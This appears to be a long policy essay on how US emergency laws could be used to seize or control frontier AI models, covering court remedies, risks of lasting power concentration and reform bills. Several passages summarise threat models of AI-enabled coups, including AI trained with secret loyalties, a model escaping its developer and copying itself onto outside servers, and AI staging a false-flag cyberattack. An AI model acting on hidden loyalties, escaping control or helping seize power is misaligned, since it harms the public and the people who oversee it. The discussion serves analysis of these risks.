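The ruling helps a company that faces a new use of an old statute. If the government claimed that the word "allocate" lets it seize model weights, it would have to explain why nobody had read the word that way since 1950, and why the Act once had a separate title on requisition. The company could raise both points without relying on the major questions doctrine, so they might appeal to all six justices in the majority.

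But the tariff ruling won't necessarily defeat every DPA order. Much of the ruling rests on Congress's special control over taxes, and an order to supply a model isn't a tax. The Court also distinguished IEEPA from a trade law that lets the president act "as he deems necessary". IEEPA lacks that phrase, but the DPA's allocation power has a very similar one. Rozenshtein also points out that Congress plainly wrote the DPA to permit some compulsion.

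The votes are hard to predict, partly because only three justices agreed that the doctrine covers emergency statutes. The dissenters accept the doctrine in domestic cases, so they might join Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett in applying it if the president ordered an American developer to retrain its model. The government would therefore try to present the order as a matter of foreign affairs or national security. That would be easier for a ban on foreign users, like the one in the June letter to Anthropic, than for an order about what a model may refuse to do.

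### How fast a court can act

In an urgent case, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order, sometimes before the government replies. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. A preliminary injunction can last until the case ends, but the judge first considers whether the challenger is likely to win and would suffer harm that money can't repair. The judge also weighs that harm against the harm to the government and the public. In wartime this comparison often favors the military, as it did when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend one of the Anthropic designations in April 2026.

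The steel companies' lawyers went to a judge's home on the night of the seizure. Another judge refused them a restraining order the next day, and they waited three weeks for an injunction. The table compares that case with two recent ones.

| Government action | First order blocking it | What happened to that order | Later ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 8 April 1952 | After 22 days | An appeals court suspended it the same day | Supreme Court ruled against the government after 55 days |
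| Worldwide tariffs, 2 April 2025 | After 56 days | An appeals court suspended it the next day | Supreme Court ruled against the government after 324 days |
| Federal ban on Anthropic, 27 February 2026 | After 27 days | The judge delayed it by seven days | Trial court ruled for Anthropic after six months |

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reported that the order was delayed for seven days, which gave the government time to appeal. Judges often allow such a delay, but it would be risky in a case about model weights. A temporary shutdown could also end before an injunction arrived. Anthropic won its injunction 17 days after filing suit in March, and the worldwide withdrawal of Fable in June lasted 18 days.

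Even a same-day order can come too late. On the evening of 15 March 2025, a judge in Washington told government lawyers to turn around planes that were flying Venezuelans out of the country under the Alien Enemies Act. The planes landed in El Salvador anyway, and the 137 men deported under the Act spent about four months in prison there. The government argued, among other things, that the planes had already left US airspace. It could make a similar argument about a file that had already reached a military server.

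### Complying first and suing later

Executives who ignore a Defense Production Act order risk up to a year in prison. They could argue at trial that the order was unlawful, but courts have rarely interpreted the law, so they couldn't be sure a judge would agree. A company that complies under protest keeps its right to sue.

This worked fairly well for the steel companies. Their managers stayed in charge, and the government gave the mills back as soon as it lost in court. It would also work for an order to put the Pentagon's requests first, since the company could restore the old queue after winning.

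Handing over weights is different, because complying is the very thing the company wants the court to prevent. The company would have good reason to go to court before the deadline, even if it had only six hours. In the meantime, it could offer to run the model for the government on its own servers, or to deliver an encrypted copy and leave the key with the court until the judge ruled. A judge reluctant to obstruct the military during an attack might find either offer easier to accept than a flat refusal, though neither would help an agency that needed full control of the model that night.

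Since a 2025 Supreme Court ruling, a federal judge can generally block an order only for the people and companies that sued. If one developer wins, others under the same order might still each need their own case.

### What secrecy does to a case

A company can't easily rebut evidence that it isn't allowed to see. The government can ask a judge to keep military secrets out of a case, under a privilege the Supreme Court recognized in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three widows had sued over the crash of an Air Force bomber and asked for the accident report. The Court let the Air Force withhold it without showing it even to the judge. The report became public decades later, and it described maintenance failures and contained little that looked like a military secret.

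Secrecy can also stop a case from starting. In February 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it couldn't prove that the government was likely to intercept their messages. If the government gave an AI company a secret order, the model's users would have the same trouble proving that it affected them.

The company itself would know about the order, but it might have to challenge it alone. In 2007 Yahoo challenged a secret order to help with surveillance. The government asked for fines of $250,000 a day if Yahoo refused, and Yahoo lost in two secret courts in 2008. Most of the file stayed sealed until 2014. Until then, Yahoo couldn't explain the dispute to its customers or ask other companies for public support. A gag order on an AI developer might keep most of its staff from learning what it had handed over.

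### After the weights have been copied

Courts are good at getting money returned. After the tariff ruling, the government began paying refunds around 11 May 2026 (Xinhua, *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds*, 2026). In June, a trade court judge urged it to go faster (Seth, *US trade court to Trump administration*, 2026). By the end of July, it had repaid about $100 billion of the $166 billion it owed (ABC News, *Trump administration pays out milestone $100 billion in tariff refunds*, 2026). Even this remedy was incomplete, because the refunds went to importers, some of whom had already passed the cost on to their customers.

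Copied weights are harder to return, and deleting them might not be enough. Officials may already have trained a second model on the first one's answers, and the engineers who studied the system will remember what they learned. Compensation would help the company's shareholders but not people who object to the government having the model, who may have more at stake.

The company might not get paid either. In 1952 the government argued that the steel companies could claim compensation later. The Supreme Court doubted this because earlier cases suggested that owners might be unable to recover from the government when officials took their property unlawfully. It added that the damage to an operating business would be hard or impossible to measure. An AI company could use this reasoning to get an early ruling, because nobody can reliably estimate the value of exclusive control of a frontier model.

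A late victory can also leave a company worse off, even if nobody has copied anything. Lin (2026) wrote that her March order restored the earlier legal position but didn't require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products. MeriTalk reports that by June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic. By the time the company won in August, it had lost much of the business.

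### Does slow review still deter officials?

Officials know that a judge may eventually read their emails, and this affects their decisions before any ruling. An emergency order usually needs a government lawyer to approve it and other people to carry it out. If the lawyer can cite *Youngstown* to predict a loss in court, the order may never be issued. Truman gave up the steel mills on the day he lost that case, although the union then went on strike for more than seven weeks.

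The law also bars federal agencies from punishing most civilian employees for disobeying an order that would require them to break the law. A company's engineer who refuses to hand over a password is in a much stronger position if a court has issued a restraining order, even one that lasts only 14 days. Cloud providers have their own lawyers and might hesitate to open a customer's servers while a judge was considering the case.

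The prospect of losing in court deters officials less when they expect to get what they want before they lose. The tariffs brought in well over $100 billion while the case went on. Kavanaugh pointed out that Trump could probably replace most of them under other statutes, so losing might have little effect on his tariff policy. Officials also rarely pay damages themselves for carrying out a policy that turns out to be unlawful, and presidents are largely immune from prosecution for official acts.

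The number of people needed to carry out an order probably matters most. Truman needed thousands of managers to run the steel industry, and any of them could have asked whether the seizure was legal. An agency might be able to copy a model's weights with only a few willing people who have the right access.

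## Would an AI crisis leave control of AI permanently concentrated?

Concentration of control means that one person, office or small group decides who may build, use or stop the strongest AI systems. It becomes lock-in when it outlasts the crisis that justified it and ordinary politics can no longer undo it. In the United States, an AI crisis in the next year or two would probably not cause lock-in, because elections, rival developers and the government's need for company engineers all make it harder. But these obstacles may weaken as AI improves, mainly because AI could do work that rulers have always needed other people to do.

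### Five steps to lock-in

For a crisis to end in lock-in, five things have to happen:

1. A crisis involving AI occurs.
2. The president, or another country's executive, takes control of the leading systems.
3. The executive keeps that control after the crisis has passed.
4. Control brings an advantage over everyone else that grows with time.
5. Opponents can no longer reverse it through votes, lawsuits or protest.

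The next table uses invented probabilities for an imaginary ten-year period and two kinds of future. In the dangerous kind, which has a 20 percent chance, the leader wants to keep power, the legislature is loyal to him, and AI is improving so fast that a small lead matters. The safer kind has an 80 percent chance.

| Step | Average | Safer future | Dangerous future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis occurs | 50% | 50% | 50% |
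| Executive takes control | 40% | 30% | 80% |
| Executive keeps control | 30% | 20% | 70% |
| Advantage grows | 30% | 20% | 70% |
| Opponents can't reverse it | 25% | 15% | 65% |
| All five | 0.45% | 0.09% | 12.7% |

If we treat the steps as independent, we multiply the averages: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.0045, or about 1 in 220. But the conditions that make one step likely also make the next one likely. If we calculate the risk in each future separately and weight the two results by the probability of each future, we get 0.8 × 0.0009 + 0.2 × 0.127, which is about 0.026, or 1 in 38. The risk is nearly six times higher even though the averages are the same, and almost all of it comes from the dangerous future.

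The correlation also changes how much we should learn from each step. If the first three steps have happened, the chance that we are in the dangerous future rises from 20 percent to 70 percent, and the chance of the last two steps is about 33 percent, compared with 7.5 percent if the steps were independent. On these numbers, a government that won't give up control after a crisis is a much worse sign than the crisis itself.

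Concentration could still be likely even if the total for this chain is low, because there are other routes to it. The US government controlled access to several frontier models in 2026 without declaring an emergency. Presidents can also declare emergencies without much of a crisis. Trump extended his energy emergency in January 2026 without further explanation, according to Lawfare. A company could also gain the same control without government involvement.

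### Which crisis would be most dangerous?

A cyber catastrophe would make the second and third steps fairly easy. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) imagines a foreign adversary using AI to attack the power grid, the financial system or water plants. Within hours the president invokes IEEPA, the DPA and his constitutional powers, and AI starts to monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions. The attack may be over in 48 hours, but nobody dismantles the monitoring, and the next emergency adds to it.

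The scenario is plausible mainly because each new model could bring new kinds of attack, so the threat would have no obvious end. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes the same problem with more ordinary systems, such as contact-tracing apps and predictive policing. If officials leave them running after a crisis, people come to see exceptional authority as routine.

If a model escaped its developer's control and copied itself onto outside computers, the government would mainly want to stop it. A shutdown would let officials forbid use of the model without letting them use it themselves. Searching for copies could concentrate more power than the shutdown, because officials might want to inspect every large data center in the country and have exclusive use of a stronger model to find the escaped one. They would also have trouble proving that the last copy was gone, so they could sincerely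 believe for years that the emergency wasn't over.

War gives a president the widest legal powers, the most deferential courts, and a reason to use AI models rather than stop them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, warns that a military facing an existential threat might rush AI systems into service without settling whose orders they should obey. Governments gave back most of the industries they took over in the world wars, such as railroads, but the United States kept its atomic weapons, which military AI systems resemble more closely.

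Mass job loss would come slowly enough for Congress to pass laws, and emergency statutes are poorly suited to it. Public ownership is a more likely response than emergency powers. Senator Sanders has proposed that the government take half the stock of the largest AI companies, and according to Gioino, he wants to pay Americans $1,000 a year from such a stake. Congress could approve the stake without an emergency, and government ownership would have no natural end date.

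Job loss could matter more at the fifth step, because workers whom AI has replaced can't usefully strike. Forethought also compares AI revenue with oil revenue. Governments funded by oil instead of taxes on their citizens often become less accountable, and the same might happen to a government funded by taxes on AI companies.

War and a large cyberattack are probably the most dangerous of the four, because in both cases officials would want to use the strongest models and could say for a long time that the threat continued.

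### Ruling without other people's help

On the night of martial law in Seoul, President Yoon needed pilots, police and special forces, and enough of them stalled for parliament to vote. Forethought argues that all rulers, including dictators, depend on soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out policy, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people may refuse. If AI could do their jobs, a ruler would no longer need their consent.

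The report is about AI that outperforms top human experts at things like hacking, weapons design and political strategy. In April 2025 it described such systems as far beyond those that existed, but models have since come much closer, at least in hacking. It estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies, if each needed about as much computation as a human brain. It then identifies three ways a small group could use such systems to take over a country.

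- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state might insist, as commander in chief, that military robots obey him. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, and never settle which comes first. He wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of it.
- **Secret loyalty.** A chief executive whose AI systems do all the company's research could tell them to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model builds it into its successor, and so on, until a government buys the result for its military.
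- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives keep the strongest model for themselves. They could use it to break into other people's military systems, or just to get better legal and political advice than their opponents. This doesn't require anyone to put AI in charge of soldiers or agencies.

One of the report's invented scenarios reverses the five steps, with a head of state taking control of AI before the crisis. Citing national security, he puts all frontier AI development under a new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. They help his party win elections by a landslide. Then they carry out a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure and make it look like a foreign power did it, which gives him a reason to invoke emergency powers.

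Secret loyalty is the most speculative of the three. Researchers have trained models that hide their aims until they can act on them, but Forethought considered these deceptions basic and easy to discover. Detection may keep up as models improve. The plotter also has to trust the system. Someone who has replaced all his human supporters with AI has nobody to warn him if it is pursuing its own aims, and he could end up seizing power for the AI instead of himself. That risk might deter a careful leader, though not a reckless one.

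Rozenshtein focuses on the US presidency and assumes much less advanced AI. He thinks presidents can gain power in five ways with tools that exist now or will within a few years. The first is the permanent emergency described above. The second is "perfect enforcement". Congress wrote harsh penalties assuming that prosecutors would never have enough staff to pursue every violation, but with AI they could pursue them all. Third, the government could flood the public with personalized messages, because the First Amendment doesn't limit the government's own speech. Fourth, military AI operates inside what the law professor Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box", where even its operators can't fully explain a decision and secrecy laws prevent everyone else from investigating it.

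The last is control of the federal bureaucracy, which has nearly three million employees. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower would give orders from the Oval Office and nothing would happen. Officials can delay an order, misread it or quietly ignore it. Rozenshtein thinks AI could end much of this. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House cost-cutting group, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. A similar system could look for signs of disloyalty in every memo. Another system, trained on the president's speeches and orders, could check each agency decision against what he would probably want.

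The email case shows only that AI can sort replies, which is much simpler than running an agency. Officials who know that software reads their memos may also become more careful about what they write. Still, Rozenshtein's basic point doesn't depend on advanced AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems under different kinds of government, found that the features that help authoritarian rule, such as merging huge databases and weak oversight, also appear in democracies and don't require highly accurate or advanced AI. A president could probably use AI to watch officials well before he could use it to replace them.

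### Would the lead grow?

A government that seized the best model but then fell behind wouldn't have lasting control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes two extremes. In one, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope easily. In the other, the first project to build AGI (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) becomes a de facto world government.

A simple model shows how they differ. Let *C* be the capability of a project's best system, and suppose *C* grows at a percentage rate of *kC*ᵃ. Here *k* is a positive constant, and *a* reflects how much a better system speeds up the research that leads to the next one.

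If *a* is zero, everyone improves at the same percentage rate, and a project that is twice as capable as its rival stays twice as capable. If *a* is above zero, the leading project's advantage grows. The rival catches up if *a* is below zero because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Nobody knows the value of *a*, and it could change once AI does most AI research. Theft, hiring and copying would shrink the lead whatever the value of *a*.

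A lead of the same length can also matter more when research speeds up. If AI made research ten times faster, a project six months ahead would lead by as much progress as used to take five years.

Government control could slow an AI project down. A national project could pool AI companies' chips, but it would probably be more bureaucratic, and some of the best researchers might leave.

### What stands in the way

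The strongest open-weight models, which anybody can download, trail the best closed ones by some months. If a president took over every American frontier company tomorrow, within a year or so the public would probably have models as good as the seized ones. In *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that open models would lag by a couple of years, but the gap has been smaller so far.

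Open weights can help a government too. Rozenshtein points out that Meta couldn't refuse to let the cost-cutting group use Llama, because anyone can run it. A president who only wants to monitor officials may not need a frontier company's permission. The developers of the best open models, which are Chinese, could also stop publishing them. And downloading a model doesn't give anyone the thousands of chips that a government could use to run far more copies of it.

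Rivalry between states makes a global monopoly on AI very hard to achieve. American orders don't bind Chinese developers, and a president who damaged his own country's AI companies would risk letting China take the lead. But rivalry does little to protect citizens from their own government. It also gives leaders their best excuse for keeping control, because there is no agreed point at which a race with another country ends.

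Elections are the best evidence that the United States hasn't reached the fifth step. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, after a year in which the administration had blacklisted one AI company and forced its newest models offline. From January they will choose which bills get a vote and which executives have to testify. Gioino reports that Robert Garcia, who is likely to chair the House Oversight Committee, described his party's plans as "Lawyer up." The new majority can refuse funding, but it would need many Republican votes to override a presidential veto. It can also publish what it finds, but it has to get the information first. Jim Himes, who is due to lead the House Intelligence Committee, has already objected that Republicans shut his committee out of interviews with the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

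A government that seized an AI company would also need its staff, who could resign. The seized model would keep working for a while if enough people stayed to run it. But rivals elsewhere would keep improving theirs, so in a fast-moving field it might be out of date within a year. Company staff therefore have bargaining power, provided they act together and the government can't easily replace them.

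Congress, courts and journalists can use AI too. Rozenshtein mentions Project Maven, a Pentagon program that analyzes video, in which 20 people with AI now do work that once took 2,000. A congressional committee with a similar gain could read every contract and email it obtained from an agency. Forethought thinks that if several projects compete, their AI systems could also check one another, which would limit the damage if one of them had a secret loyalty. But AI can't help a committee that can't get the documents, and classification could keep the committee from seeing the most important ones.

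These forces make it hard for an executive to keep control of AI against serious opposition today. But they could all weaken at once if AI took over AI research. The government would need fewer engineers, and a gap of a few months between open and closed models would represent much more progress. Whoever held the best system might also get better at winning elections and hiding from auditors. The correlated calculation is therefore a better guide to the danger than the independent one, although both use made-up numbers.

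### Who should control the strongest systems?

#### A government-led project

Aschenbrenner thinks the US government will end up running the development of superintelligence whether people like it or not. He expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. Companies might "voluntarily" merge their efforts and work with the Pentagon roughly as Boeing does, so researchers wouldn't necessarily become federal employees.

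He thinks this would also be the least bad option. He argues that a startup can't protect its weights from Chinese intelligence. Competing companies can't easily agree to slow down when a safety test looks worrying, but a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to work on safety. He also argues that superintelligence would be a weapon, and societies don't normally leave weapons to private executives. The head of a private lab might become able to overthrow the government without the staff's help, since AI would have replaced most of them. He points out that nobody keeps nuclear weapons safe by giving lots of companies their own arsenals. He trusts courts, laws and long-standing constitutional norms more than the special boards of AI companies, and he wants Congress involved and perhaps Senate confirmation for the project's key officials.

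This is a strong case against leaving superintelligence to a chief executive, but he counts generals who refuse illegal orders among the checks on government, and AI could replace them too.

Others give the security argument more weight. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, and cites a congressional commission that recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. An opinion article in Fortune (2026), published after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, is more moderate. It proposes partnerships in which companies keep innovating and the government decides how the military uses their AI.

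#### Nationalization to protect the public

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants public ownership of AI companies because he distrusts their owners. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't stay in the hands of "oligarchs" while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at risk. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), he calls this "a sovereignty question", says the owners should get nothing, and names the DPA as the means of taking over the companies.

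He set out how that might work a year earlier in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. He argues that if the AI industry is as vital to national security as its executives say, it is too important to belong to a few billionaires. When the AI bubble bursts and the companies ask for help, he writes, the government could pay them almost nothing for their services or put them into receivership. He concedes that the DPA may not allow outright nationalization and suggests that Congress restore the act's old requisition title. He also hopes that adding justices to the Supreme Court, or threatening to, would make the Court drop its 1952 steel ruling.

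Ackerman's argument that nobody elected the people who now make these decisions is hard to answer, but the remedy is riskier than he allows. Without the steel ruling, every later president, including those he would fear, would also find it easier to seize an industry.

Other supporters of public control propose more limited measures. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes nationalizing the companies only if investors turn them down. It argues that founders who promised to serve humanity yielded to the same market incentives as everyone else. Senator Sanders would have the government use its shares and board seats to block decisions it considered harmful.

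The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* proposes government-paid directors who could read a company's internal documents but not vote, under an order that expires after a year unless the government renews it. But the essay also says a president could ignore a Supreme Court ruling against the plan in a true emergency, and in that case the expiry date wouldn't reassure many people.

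#### Several competing projects

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, calls it "very unclear" whether merging Western projects would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power.

They expect a single project to face less pressure to cut corners, since it would have no Western competitor. But governments could also reduce that pressure by regulating several projects, and competitors have reasons to expose one another's mistakes and to look more responsible. A merged project might extend the American lead over China, or provoke China into merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the model weights. The merged project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but would attract more serious attacks.

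Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Outsiders would have worse access to advanced AI, fewer people would have the skill to detect an AI system's secret loyalty, and the project would be closely tied to the government. Its designers could add checks and balances, or let many companies sell services based on its models. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that those rules would last, because the project could ignore them once it had enough power, whereas a company with competitors has to sell its products to survive.

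However, if an advanced system could turn out to be uncontrollable, each additional project is another chance for somebody to build one that does. People who worry most about AI escaping human control therefore have good reason to want fewer projects, while those who worry most about dictators have good reason to want more. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) explores a third option, a project shared by several countries.

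#### Leaving it to the market

Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) of the Cato Institute say in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* that the greatest risk is the government getting the power to pick winners at all. They want Congress to reject federal ownership stakes and to stop agencies from favoring companies through contracts, export controls or informal pressure.

*Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) argues that a government that owned part of an AI company would also be its regulator and customer. It might go easy on the company to protect the share price, or get access to users' data that it couldn't otherwise collect. The paper also compares AI in 2026 with the internet in 1996, when officials would have had little chance of picking the future winners.

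There is some evidence for the fear that an AI crisis would leave control of AI permanently concentrated. Fortune (2026) cites a Cato estimate that the Trump administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies. The R Street Institute says the administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Frazier (2026) objects in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* that the June export controls singled out Anthropic.

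The Cato writers accept some rules, such as existing laws against fraud and limits on the government's own use of AI, but they say much less about what happens if competition fails. Forethought thinks the high cost of training gives the AI industry many features of a natural monopoly. On one difficult science benchmark, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score as of April 2025.

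If Congress refused every form of central control, power over AI might still end up with three or four chief executives whom voters can't remove. If the field then shrank to one company, that company could keep its best model for itself, and its customers would have no other supplier. Defenders of the market can fairly reply that a company can't arrest anyone and that today's leading companies may not stay ahead. Their argument is strongest while new companies can still catch up.

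### What would change people's minds

Much of the disagreement is about whether a lead in AI keeps growing. The most useful evidence would be the gap between the best closed model and the best open or foreign one, measured every few months as AI does more of the research. The measurement should include both how many months behind the other models are and which tasks only the leader's model can do. If the gap widened for two years, Cato's confidence in competition would look misplaced and the case for outside control would be stronger. If the gap stayed small, a government would struggle to keep an advantage from anything it seized, and permanent concentration of control would be unlikely.

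People also disagree about how soon leaders could manage without human help. If a frontier AI company lost most of its researchers and still kept up with its rivals, that would be a strong sign that the government no longer needed those researchers either. It would be a more alarming sign if an army put large numbers of autonomous weapons under one person's command. But if agencies that adopt AI still can't function without experienced staff, officials will keep much of their power to refuse orders.

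Experiments could test whether outsiders can detect secret loyalties in AI models. One team would hide a loyalty in a model, and independent auditors would try to find it, some with full access to the training data and some without. If auditors whose own models were weaker usually succeeded, a single national project would be less worrying, because outsiders could check it. If they repeatedly failed, that would support Forethought's preference for several projects.

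We can see in 2027 whether officials give up control, when the new Congress asks the administration for the unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models. A better test would come after a real AI emergency. If a president ended the special measures while he could still plausibly claim that the threat continued, Aschenbrenner's trust in constitutional habits would be more convincing. That trust would be much harder to defend if a president used a federal stake to make a model favor his party.

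## Which rules would allow fast action and still return power?

Rules on emergency powers tend to fail in four ways. They are too slow for a real emergency, legislators renew the powers out of habit, a president can veto attempts to end them, or officials avoid the rules by using another law with weaker limits. American reformers have proposed ways to address each problem, but no single proposal addresses all four.

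### Thirty days, then a vote

Under the NEA, an emergency can continue unless Congress has the votes to override a veto. The U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a bill with sponsors from both parties, would still let a president declare an emergency and use its powers the same day, but they would lapse after 30 days unless Congress passed a joint resolution of approval. Congress would have to vote again every year. It could approve some of the powers the president had named and reject others. A president who failed to get approval couldn't declare an emergency over the same circumstances again that term.

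Under this rule, a president could not use a veto to keep an emergency in force, because it would continue only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. Trump's border-wall emergency of 15 February 2019 would have ended on 17 March, since the House had already voted against it. Avoiding a vote, as House leaders did over the 2025 tariff emergencies, would end an emergency instead of prolonging it.

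Thirty days should be enough time for Congress to vote on the resolution. Committees could hold it for only 10 days, and limits on Senate debate would prevent a filibuster, so a simple majority could approve it. Congress authorized military force within three days of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The 30-day limit has a dangerous exception. If an attack "or another national emergency" physically prevents Congress from meeting, the 30 days start only when Congress next convenes. That makes sense after a bombing, but a president whose troops closed the Capitol, as Yoon's tried to close South Korea's National Assembly, could argue that the 30 days hadn't begun.

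The bill also leaves a large gap, because emergencies that use only IEEPA would keep the present rules. One of its sponsors, the Tennessee Democrat Steve Cohen, complained that "an emergency declared during the Carter Administration should not still be in effect". He meant the 1979 Iran emergency, but that one relies on IEEPA, so the bill probably wouldn't change it. The bill would probably also exempt the 2015 emergency over cyberattacks, which is one of the most likely to support an order about AI.

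The law professor Ilya Somin wants limits to cover IEEPA too, and in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026) he urges Congress to use its present opportunity to start limiting emergency powers. According to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026), he and the legal scholar Joshua Braver would let a declaration last only 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session. Actions under IEEPA would last 30 or 60 days unless Congress extended them, and courts could examine whether the threat was "unusual and extraordinary".

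This would close the gap but create a lot of work. The Brennan Center counted 51 emergencies in force on 5 November 2026, so even one vote a year on each would mean about one vote a week. Members would probably soon approve most of them without much thought.

Both proposals also do little when the president's party is loyal and holds a majority. The 52 senators who voted to keep Trump's energy emergency in February 2025 would have been enough to approve it.

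Congress has considered the 30-day idea for years. Aftergood (2019), in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”*, described a Senate version. These are the main recent bills:

- **ARTICLE ONE Act.** Cohen and Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, reintroduced it on 20 August 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Steve Cohen's *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026). An earlier version passed a House committee in September 2024.
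- **H.R. 125.** The U.S. House of Representatives' *Limiting Emergency Powers Act of 2025* (2025), from the Arizona Republican Andy Biggs, also has a 30-day limit. PolicySoup's *Limiting Emergency Powers Act of 2025* (2025) adds that approved emergencies would need a new vote after two years, and lists the bill as still in committee.
- **H.R. 3908.** This other Cohen bill would require approval and end every emergency after five years. Congress Docket's *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025) shows no action since June 2025.
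- **REPUBLIC Act.** The Congressional Record (2025) shows that Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, filed it in January 2025 as an amendment to an immigration bill. The Senate passed the immigration bill without it.

Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed will expire when its term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats could pass a new version after that, but Trump could veto it. Congress could try to avoid a veto by delaying the new rules until January 2029, so that neither party would know which president they would bind first.

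### Making each renewal harder

Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, tried to solve the problem of majorities loyal to the president in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). He would let a president act alone for a week or two. A simple majority in Congress could then extend the emergency for about two months, but each later extension would need a larger majority, up to 80 percent. South Africa's constitution has a milder version of this rule. The table applies Ackerman's percentages to both chambers and assumes that every member votes.

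| Extension | Share needed | House votes | Senate votes | Senators who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Over 50% | 218 | 51 | 50 |
| Second | 60% | 261 | 60 | 41 |
| Third | 70% | 305 | 70 | 31 |
| Fourth and later | 80% | 348 | 80 | 21 |

Trump's energy emergency, which is still in force, had 52 supporters in the Senate. That could have been enough to pass the first vote, but it would have been eight short of the 60 needed for the second, so the emergency would have lapsed in the spring of 2025.

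Requiring a larger majority for each renewal doesn't help much when few legislators object. The September 2026 stopgap that extended the DPA got enough votes in both chambers to pass even the 80 percent test. Ackerman partly addresses this by proposing to give the opposition party a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that its members have a better chance of finding grounds to object.

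The plan could also end emergency powers too early. If AI-run attacks on hospitals went on for eight months, 21 senators could take away the president's powers, or demand something unrelated in return for their votes. A simple majority could avoid this by passing an ordinary law that gave the president the same powers, but it could also do that when there was no real emergency. France passed a similar law in 2017. Only a constitutional amendment could prevent a majority in Congress from passing such a law.

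### Breaking the law openly

Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks some emergencies are better handled outside the law. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003) he argues that officials who believe the country is in grave danger may break the law if they openly admit what they have done. The public and its representatives then decide whether to approve. Congress could protect the officials from lawsuits, or prosecutors could charge them.

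In 1861, Abraham Lincoln acted first and sought approval from Congress afterward. While Congress was in recess after the Civil War began, he enlarged the army and suspended habeas corpus. In July he told Congress that he had acted, "whether strictly legal or not", believing it would approve. Congress approved his military measures that August and passed a law on habeas corpus in 1863.

Gross's approach is fast, and it leaves no standing power for a later president to use or for Congress to renew by habit. It would suit an official who had to cut electricity to a data center immediately because an AI model there was attacking hospitals. Everyone would see the shutdown, and the official could explain it to Congress the next morning.

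It works much less well for copying model weights, because an official who copied them would have a strong reason to keep it secret. The threat of punishment is also weaker than it looks, because presidents are largely immune and can pardon subordinates for federal crimes. If the president's party controls Congress, approval may be automatic.

### Would H.R. 7688 restrain presidents?

Reforming the National Emergencies Act wouldn't restrict the Defense Production Act (DPA), because the president can use the DPA without declaring an emergency. The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688), a U.S. House bill, would extend the DPA to September 2031 and tie at least part of Title I to declared emergencies.

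It is unclear how large that part would be. The Congressional Research Service thinks the president could use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. But the bill puts this condition in the subsection about controlling the "general distribution" of a material in the civilian market. Read literally, the condition wouldn't apply to an ordinary rated order, or to an order like the one Hegseth threatened to give Anthropic.

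The main new limit on those orders would remove the words "or appropriate" from the current standard, so the president would have to deem an order "necessary" to promote the national defense. Another change would hurt AI companies by letting agencies waive their own regulations to speed up purchases of critical technologies. Several of a company's best arguments against a DPA order come from those regulations.

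If the Congressional Research Service's broader reading is correct, the bill might encourage presidents to declare more emergencies. They give up little by declaring one, and Lawfare describes Trump's emergency orders as a routine tool of domestic policy. The Pentagon uses rated orders all the time, so a president would probably declare a standing emergency just so the Pentagon could keep using them. That declaration could then give the president many other powers. For a foreign cyberattack, the president might not need a new declaration, because the 2015 emergency is still in force.

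The bill would remove one reason to declare an emergency, since a declaration would no longer let the government skip notifying Congress about large Defense Production Act loans. But the bill would also drop the requirement that Congress pass an act before purchases and subsidies exceed a set amount.

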